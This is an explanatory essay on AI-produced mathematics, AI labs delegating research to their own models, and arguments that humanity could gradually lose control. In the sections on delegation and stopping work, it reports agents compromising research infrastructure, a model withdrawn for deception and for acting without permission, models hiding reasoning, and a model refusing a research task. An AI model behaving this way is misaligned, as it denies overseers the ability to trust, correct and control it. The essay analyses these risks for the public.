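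Others expect AI to do much of the explaining as well. McBurnett lists several early attempts. Rubinstein had three AI systems write a 265-page exposition of the Riemann proof under his direction, followed by a 45-page outline of a shortened version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents that distil large amounts of machine-made mathematics for people, with mathematicians as interpreters. (Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July, though he notes that his views are older than that.)

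Tao is less impressed with AI's exposition so far. He finds that it gives too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones, and he worries that too much polish hides which steps are hard. As a young man, he wrote frustrated notes all over a paper by Jean Bourgain, and he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by working through difficult papers like it.

Lean cannot check an explanation in English. An AI could describe a true theorem fluently but get the idea behind it wrong, and readers might not notice. The Turkish students who practised with a tutoring chatbot similarly overestimated how much they had learned. One could test an explanation by asking mathematicians who had read it to apply its central idea to a new problem without help, much as the four grandmasters did with concepts from AlphaZero.

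### Conferences, hiring and prizes

The number of new results makes this more pressing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which is only a rough guide to their depth. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a year was four. OpenAI alone released 706 results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and the people who referee such work are mostly unpaid volunteers.

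STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video in which one author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, whereas the two previous editions had drawn about 800.

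A limit of five papers will not affect most researchers. The video is more promising because it resembles the talk in Tao's rule, but an author can rehearse a script, and viewers cannot interrupt a recording to ask why a step works.

In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a proposal for hiring committees from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove most of the reward for mass-producing papers. It would also favour older candidates, who have work from before AI could have done it for them.

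The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit and responsibility for people. But it isn't obvious how to divide credit for the Riemann proof among them, since Alpöge directed Claude and many others are now trying to understand the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, wrote its rules before anyone expected a proof like this and has not decided whether to pay.

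### What is left for mathematicians to decide

Alpöge chose his question long before he had Claude's help, and people can still choose theirs, but they may become worse at it. Defector argues that mathematicians develop their taste for good conjectures while struggling to prove old ones, so if AI settles the old ones first, there could be fewer good new questions. Bainbridge described a similar concern about plant operators who had never run a plant by hand. There is no evidence yet either way in mathematics, and Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to suggest more new questions than people would have thought of alone.

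Judging which results matter is partly forecasting. A mathematician who calls a theorem important often means it will help prove others, and an AI might learn to predict that better than she can. But she may also mean that it is beautiful, or that it answers something people have long wanted to know. A more accurate machine could not take over that judgment, because the judgment doesn't aim at accuracy. Tao thinks the stage AI can speed up least is the slow process of agreeing on what belongs in the textbooks.

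Nobody can understand something on someone else's behalf. A mathematician who wants to know why the primes behave as they do still has to study the material, even if an AI gives her something excellent to work from. Etingof and Gerovitch tell young mathematicians that there is no race with AI to win. They want the profession to value what they call "intellectual agency", which includes deep understanding, judgment and the communication of ideas.

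In this respect mathematics resembles Go, where professionals kept playing after AlphaGo's move 37. But unlike Go fans, governments and universities pay mathematicians partly for results. An engineer can use Schoenfeld's error limit without knowing why it holds. The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry, quoted in The Week, asked how anyone could justify funding a university department if AI advances knowledge faster and more cheaply. Mathematicians could therefore lose the paid time they now have to choose questions and understand the answers, even if they keep the ability to do so.

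### Why few other fields have such a checker

Mathematicians agree on the rules of inference, and a formal proof contains everything a computer needs to check it. Hardly any other subject works like this. Whether a diagnosis is right depends on the patient's condition, which a proof checker can't examine. A physical theory can be consistent and still not describe our universe, so physicists have to test it by experiment.

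Outside mathematics, software is the field best suited to formally checked proofs. Lean's website shows a proof that a search through a sorted list never skips the item it is looking for. That task is easy to state exactly, but a hospital that wants a program to show the most urgent message first must begin by defining "urgent", and formal checks would not catch a bad definition.

In most public decisions, people disagree mainly about definitions. Suppose an AI supplied a formal proof that a pension reform was fair to people not yet born. A proof checker could verify every inference within minutes. People would then argue about the proof's definition of "fair" and about the forecasts of births and wages used as axioms. They would have to judge these without a checker, and the AI that chose them might know far more about pensions than they do.

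A checker also helps developers train AI, since it can mark millions of attempts without human help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can test definitively, including ways to improve AI. If so, AI may advance fastest in subjects where its answers are easy to verify. Its record in those subjects would be weak evidence of how good its advice is on pensions, for example, because no program can mark that advice in the same way.

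## AI companies that delegate research to their own systems

AI companies now give their own systems a growing share of their AI research. Results in this field are often easy to verify, because researchers can test whether a new training method raises a model's scores. The companies' staff know the technology better than the doctors and students who use it, so if anyone can rely heavily on AI and still understand what it is doing, they should be able to.

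Good's argument about the last invention depends on machines that design better machines without people. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement, and nobody has achieved it, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. OpenAI also uses the phrase more loosely for any process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which has already begun.

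### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

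OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, reports success rates for the company's coding agents, which write and run code by themselves. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents can do some tasks that would take a person days, but they still fail at most of those that would take an afternoon.

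The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure from August to October.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
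| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

These figures are estimates made partly with AI. In September OpenAI used an AI "agentic classifier" to judge whether agents had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and sorted the rest by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI updated its method for November, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The figures overstate the agents' progress if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents, and understate it if researchers have started to delegate harder work.

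By October, researchers were running an average of 5.7 agent workdays each per calendar day, or about 46 hours of work. Someone who did nothing but read for eight hours could spend about ten minutes on each of those hours. Much of that time may be spent waiting for programs to finish, but nobody can follow that much work in detail. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is only a rough sign of how much they depend on the agents.

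### Anthropic's figures

Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, Business Standard reported. In August, Anthropic said Claude led 26 percent of its research and development. This is a better measure of delegation, because the share of code doesn't show who decided what the code should do. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, Infobae explained. People were involved in every task Anthropic measured.

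METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered both figures very uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

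Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's account of how far the delegation has gone.

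### TasteVal and the claim that taste stays human

OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause. Researchers call much of this "taste". If people continue to supply the taste, they will direct the work even when agents do nearly all of it, which is the arrangement Licklider hoped for.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this claim. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measured the last two.

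1. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on.
2. A "researcher", either a person or an AI model, described an experiment in words.
3. A fixed AI system wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, so skill at programming made little difference.
4. The researcher designed the next experiment, and continued until it had used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or five days had passed.

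The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

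Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. Results for single problems often differed by orders of magnitude, which makes the average sensitive to the choice of problems. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight problems. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

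The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, while their ability to go beyond it has improved more slowly.

People were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as would be normal in real research. The multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half, but with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

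Another Claude model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the finding offers only limited reassurance.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, in which agents did worse. A team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars in computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both submissions. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Still, the failure is consistent with TasteVal's limits, since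 choosing what to work on and when to give up matters much more in open-ended research.

People still mostly choose which problems to study, but they can no longer count on being the ones who design the experiments. Not all of OpenAI's staff expect people to keep choosing the problems. Staff credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited the company's agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. One employee told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, Infobae reported.

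Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### How researchers come to know less about their own work

Staff at Anthropic said they hand Claude tasks that are easy to check, low-stakes, or boring. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. But many also said they started with simple tasks and handed over more complex ones as their trust grew, even though complex work is usually harder to check.

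Researchers also don't learn from the tasks they hand over, as happened with the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Professional researchers start with far more knowledge than those programmers did, but the systems they work on change every few months, so what they knew about last year's systems may no longer apply.

OpenAI's September report contains an early sign of this. Several teams held sessions where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead. OpenAI says this removed a bottleneck, and it surely did for researchers with broken experiments. But those conversations probably also taught newcomers how the infrastructure worked. They probably showed the people who ran it what kept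 breaking, too, whereas an agent can fix the same fault for thirty people without any of them learning that it is common.

People then delegate the checking. OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring training runs, which involves watching an uneventful display for a long time. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of task, so it makes sense to give it to a machine. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise used a system built on Opus 5.5 to audit the runs in their study for cheating, including Opus 5.5's own runs. They confirmed by hand every violation it flagged. It flagged none in the leading models' final submissions, which may be correct, but readers have to trust the model's judgment of its own work to some extent.

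Competition makes it hard for a company to pause for a month whenever its staff lose track of the research, though such pauses would largely solve the problem. Suppose two companies each take four weeks to improve their model, but one spends an extra week after each round working out why the model improved. After a year, that company has finished ten rounds and its rival thirteen. If customers and investors choose the better model, the slower company loses the money it needs to keep studying its improvements.

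In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to help develop ways to slow everyone down together. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down. But he also said OpenAI was pursuing self-improvement because it was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

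### Being able to stop and knowing when to

A person has nominal control over a system if it will stop when she tells it to, and effective control if she also knows when to stop it. A train passenger can pull the emergency handle, but he usually can't tell that a signal has failed two miles ahead. Delegating research to AI systems can leave a research director in much the same position, with full authority to halt a training run but no way of knowing that it should be halted.

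AI companies have nominal control, and they have used it. In July OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

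The October decision is a good example of effective control, because staff found the problem before customers did. In July, the warning came after the agents had already done the damage. Both problems had visible signs. A harder case would be a model that passed every test but did something odd that one of its designers would have noticed if she had followed the work closely.

Stopping one model doesn't necessarily stop the work. In August OpenAI restricted where staff could run Astra, and the computing they used for models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Staff shifted to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

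Companies also need measurements that still work, because a limit is of little use if people can't agree on whether it has been passed. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but lowered its confidence in that estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvement, Benzinga (2026) reported. After METR's report in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

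The British government's AI Security Institute gave a similar warning on 29 November in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but qualified this with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It stated more firmly that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also thought recursive self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Burnham had the letter published and made human control one of his principles for an international agreement.

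The institute has good evidence that AI's capabilities are growing quickly. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone used to double every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five. Nobody has a similar measure for people's ability to oversee AI, so the institute's claim that capabilities are growing faster than oversight is a judgment. But it comes from people who test these models for a living, and the stated uncertainty seems about right.

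Some of the companies' employees are more alarmed. On 24 November the American news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources on the mood at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many staff doubted that the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Sources said that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

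OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The two dozen anonymous sources are a tiny part of both companies and may be more worried than their colleagues. But Anthropic's point about internal models is important because those models can still do research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration METR measured were unreleased. Withholding such models protects customers but doesn't reduce the company's own dependence on them.

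### Reasons to expect slower delegation

Agents are still too unreliable for people to stop paying attention. Naam calculates that they succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. TechRadar reported that work that looks finished can still need heavy correction. A researcher whose agent fails half the time has to keep checking its work, and she learns something each time she fixes a mistake. This protection weakens as agents improve and checking every result stops being worth her time.

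Computing power also limits how fast AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 waiting for experiments to run. Agents that write code ten times as fast would cut the total to 64 days, making the project about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI expects such bottlenecks to matter more as agents take over the rest of the work. If better research taste also let an AI get the same result with 2.3 times less computing power, the wait would fall to 26 days and the total to 30. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured the 2.3 figure on problems small enough for a single chip, and it may not hold for a training run that uses thousands.

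METR saw no serious bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. Both findings could be right if the money went mainly into staff and experiments, and in that case AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR's 80 percent suggests.

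### Whether people need AI to make AI safe

The companies' main defence of delegation is that people need AI's help to solve the safety problems in time, the same defence Altman and Pachocki gave for automation. In April 2026 Anthropic published an encouraging example. Nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 percent of the performance gap the project had set out to close. The Next Web reported that two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

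The comparison overstates the agents' ability, because they had perhaps ten times as many working hours. They also had a score showing how much of the gap remained. Researchers have no such score for whether a model more capable than its testers will behave well next year, and a wrong answer could look convincing for a long time. AI can probably help a great deal with the parts of safety research that people can verify, and delegating those would leave researchers more time for the rest.

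OpenAI wrote in September that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. Its staff's documented working time on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September through hiring and transfers, the largest absolute increase of any research area. That is a promising use of the time that agents save, provided the staff spend it learning how the models work, not just supervising more agents.

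## The argument that humanity could lose control gradually

AI companies are handing their research over to AI one task at a time, while keeping the power to stop. Whole societies could hand over their work in the same way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this process could lead humanity to permanently lose its influence over its future, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

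### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues call economies, states and cultures, as well as AI, "aligned" to the extent that they give people what they want.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without people's labour, taxes, consent and participation.
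3. AI that does these jobs better or more cheaply removes the need for people. Firms and governments that keep people in the work lose ground to those that don't.
4. Each system then has less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make it do so. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system pushes the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws raise their profits.
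6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to feed themselves.

The second step is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that didn't need workers. In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A café owner doesn't have to care about her customers to serve them good coffee. She serves it because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would mostly disappear, and businesses would serve whoever still had money to spend.

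Culture depends on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI came to write, recommend and even consume much of culture, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, so it's a weak example of people losing control of culture.

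The fourth step is the most open to doubt. A government that no longer needs its citizens has one less reason to treat them well, but that alone doesn't give it a motive to harm them. Law, habit and conviction might keep it decent for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues name some forces that would work against this, such as AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI

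Suppose a country collects 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion from taxes on what people earn and buy and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. If a tenth of its people stopped working and buying for a year in protest, the government would lose about 8 billion. If AI took over most of the work, so that 20 billion came from people and 80 billion from company profits, the same protest would cost the government about 2 billion, and far fewer people would have jobs they could stop doing.

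Something like this already happens in what political scientists call rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. AI could reduce citizens' influence more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to staff its police force and ministries.

| What citizens can do | When the state needs them | When AI pays for the state and does most of its work |
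|---|---|---|
| Strike or withhold taxes | Revenue falls quickly | Revenue hardly changes |
| Refuse orders as soldiers, police or clerks | A crackdown can fail | Few people are left to refuse |
| Protest in the streets | Police may side with the crowd | AI surveillance may break up the protest before it starts |
| Ask for better schools | The economy needs skilled workers | The economy gains little from them |
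| Vote | The government can lose office | The same, if elections stay honest and ministers can direct the AI |
| Go to court | A judge can block a decision | The same, if judges still understand laws that AI has drafted |
| Appeal to officials' conscience | Officials have families and neighbours | The same, for the officials who remain |

The pressures in the last three rows may be stronger than the argument implies. Pensioners can't strike and seldom serve in the army, yet democratic governments are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Norway has remained a stable democracy since it found oil in 1969. But neither case is conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegian soldiers, nurses and taxpayers. No country has yet tested whether votes still influence governments when citizens have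 nothing else to withhold.

A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed but give the state a new hold over them. People whose whole income comes from one ministry will hesitate to protest against it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve an economic problem by relying more on the state just as the state's own reasons to serve them were weakening. Owning shares in the AI companies outright would be somewhat safer for citizens than receiving a monthly payment, though a government could seize the shares too.

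### How people could lose control without any AI disobeying

Suppose a minister asks an AI to decide benefit claims faster, and it does. The treasury asks another to cut costs, and it recommends closing the local offices where people used to argue with a clerk. The police ask a third to help prevent riots. Each system does its task well, but nobody asked any of them to make sure that citizens could still get a bad decision changed.

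Building AI that obeys therefore isn't enough to prevent this kind of loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a related argument that institutions will remove human judgment if they see it as an expensive bottleneck, even while people keep their voting rights and formal authority. That's quite plausible for a benefits office. The paper also calls the loss permanent, but societies sometimes protect slow human judgment on purpose. Many countries keep juries, for example, even though they are expensive and often inconvenient for the state.

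The loss of control could also begin in individual conversations with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues point out that people working with AI might produce things that no longer reflect their values and still outcompete people working without it.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be irreversible because people would need the powers they had lost in order to regain it. Even the most brutal governments of the past relied on human farmers, clerks and soldiers, and tended to collapse if they failed those people badly enough. AI would remove that limit by doing their work. Fewer people would have the skills to take the work back, because they would have little reason to spend years training for a job they expected a machine to do. A country that returned the work to people would fall behind its rivals. In time, the food supply might depend on AI, so shutting the AI down would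 disrupt it.

The scenario counts as an existential catastrophe because the loss of control would be permanent. The term covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities. Even the milder version would be a grave loss if permanent, because people who came to dislike their situation could never change it.

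If the state's AI does what officials tell it, it is also hard to see why the loss of control would be irreversible. A reforming president could order the AI to reopen the offices and end the surveillance. The scenario would then be a few people holding power over everyone else, which is terrible but familiar, and later rulers could undo it. Kulveit and colleagues expect instead that AI will work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to oversee, so the president's authority would also be nominal. They may be right, but then the argument depends on a failure of oversight, even if AI never rebels.

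### AI that does what people intend

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes a separate argument that AI can reduce people's agency by faithfully serving their intentions.

1. Many researchers call an AI safe if it does what people intend.
2. People's intentions aren't fixed. They come from biology, upbringing and surroundings, and AI is becoming part of the surroundings.
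3. A system that is trained to satisfy intentions can succeed by meeting them, or by steering people towards intentions that are easier to meet.
4. People may not notice, because feeling in control of an action is different from being its real cause, and evolution gave them no reliable defence against losing the second while keeping the first.
5. So unless designers penalise the loss of agency separately, a powerful system will tend to cause it.

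Someone who likes Thai and Italian food equally might lose an option in this way. Her assistant starts with a score of 5 out of 10 for each, and after every dinner it moves that cuisine's score halfway towards her rating. The first Thai meal happens to be bad and she rates it 2, so Thai drops to 3.5. The assistant then recommends Italian, and as long as she rates those dinners around 5, it never recommends Thai again. After a year she thinks of herself as someone who prefers Italian. The assistant brought this about while doing what she wanted every evening, which was to find her a good dinner.

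Mitelut and colleagues simulated simple learning systems of this general kind, which recommended actions truthfully and never coerced anyone. Chance differences grew and narrowed the simulated people's choices. When the systems could also influence values, the people's goals changed drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

Mitelut and colleagues show with simulations that this can happen in a simple world, but they conclude that intent-aligned AI *will* converge on it, which is a much stronger claim. Real people get bored with pasta, and have friends who persuade them to go to a Thai restaurant. A system that sometimes tried the neglected option would also avoid the trap in the dinner example.

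They anticipate the objection that people who ask an AI to cure cancer also intend to remain free, so a system that took their freedom would not be aligned with their intentions. They answer that preserving agency has to be a separate and primary goal. This reply is only half convincing, because the objection is right that "intention" should include the wish to remain free. It is better as engineering advice, since people who ask for a restaurant rarely mention that they want to keep their tastes broad.

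As one remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose a hard limit on how much AI may influence people's values. They also want AI, increasingly in place of people, to judge how an action will affect people's future agency. This second remedy is less attractive, because people would then defer to a machine about whether they were deferring too much. They also suggest that an AI able to predict someone's choices well enough, for example more than 30 percent of the time, could count as having pre-empted her agency. But people can still make their own choices when someone else predicts them, as when a waiter knows what a regular customer will order.

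### Owners and voters with loyal AI

If AI keeps following human instructions, the people who own it or vote on its use could tell it to protect their interests. An owner could live on the profits, and voters could elect a government that instructs its AI to keep them informed and in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay prosperous by owning capital, but doubt they would keep their power. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the important assets before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats didn't own the factories, whereas shareholders in AI companies own the new source of wealth. Many aristocrats also stayed rich for generations, so their loss was at most relative. Neither point is reassuring for the many people who own hardly any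 capital.

A better reply is that competition rewards delegation. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. One insists on understanding every major decision her AI makes and earns 5 percent a year. The other lets his AI decide and earns 10 percent. After twenty years her fortune has grown 2.7-fold and his 6.7-fold, so she holds 28 percent of their combined wealth. She is much richer than before, but a growing share of the economy belongs to people who no longer check what their AIs decide. The investor who delegates can still choose how to spend his money, at least while he understands enough to tell whether his AI is serving him.

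Loyal AI ought to warn both investors about this. But each AI serves its own client, and the best advice for a client whose rivals are delegating may be to delegate too. Two excellent divorce lawyers can likewise leave both spouses poorer. Yet good lawyers also settle cases, and loyal AI systems might be far better than people at negotiating agreements that everyone keeps. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining among their own remedies. Loyal AI would therefore weaken their argument a good deal if most people had it and it improved cooperation faster than it intensified competition, but nobody knows yet whether it would.

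### AI advisers on the citizens' side

AI could also strengthen people as citizens. A residents' association that can't afford a planning lawyer can now ask an assistant to read a 900-page proposal and find the provision that would double traffic on their street. Meta appeals to this hope when it promises to give everyone a superintelligence of their own.

AI advice is a real gain for citizens, but the developer also has an AI, and probably a better one. And if the state no longer needed its citizens, they might understand perfectly what the government was doing and still have nothing to bargain with. They would be in a stronger position if they used the advice to write protections into law while the state still needed their taxes and their work.

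Relying on an adviser can carry its own cost. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of a person with an AI adviser. In simplified form, it measures her disempowerment as

D = V(alone) − V(with the adviser).

The first term is what she could have achieved with no adviser, and the second is what she can expect as things now stand. Both terms use the goals she had at the start. If she could have reached 60 alone and can expect to reach 80 with the adviser, D is −20, so by this measure she has gained.

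But the model also measures what she can still secure by her own choices, whatever the adviser tells her. Under certain assumptions, this amount falls as the adviser's influence grows. It might drop from 60 to 30 while she still receives 80 and D stays at −20, because a benevolent adviser makes up the difference. She'd notice the loss only if the adviser changed or disappeared. Her goals never change in the model, so the danger it describes, "goals intact and hands tied", differs from the one that worries Mitelut and colleagues. The model shows what follows from its assumptions, but experiments would have to test whether ordinary advice from a chatbot works like this.

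### Whether people would notice and correct course

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios overlook how societies have often reacted to technologies they feared. In his view, the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so they describe a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. But people act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off movements, bans or serious conflict long before the technology arrived, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

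He is right that attitudes won't stay the same while everything else changes. The 1,224 employees of AI companies who asked for help slowing down in July 2026 were reacting to a loss of control they expected.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance to a gradual loss of control might fail. Economic growth could hide the fact that people are making a smaller share of the decisions. In a simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so workers would see their pay grow for years and have little time to respond once it fell. The companies that gain from automation would also have money to spend on persuading people not to worry.

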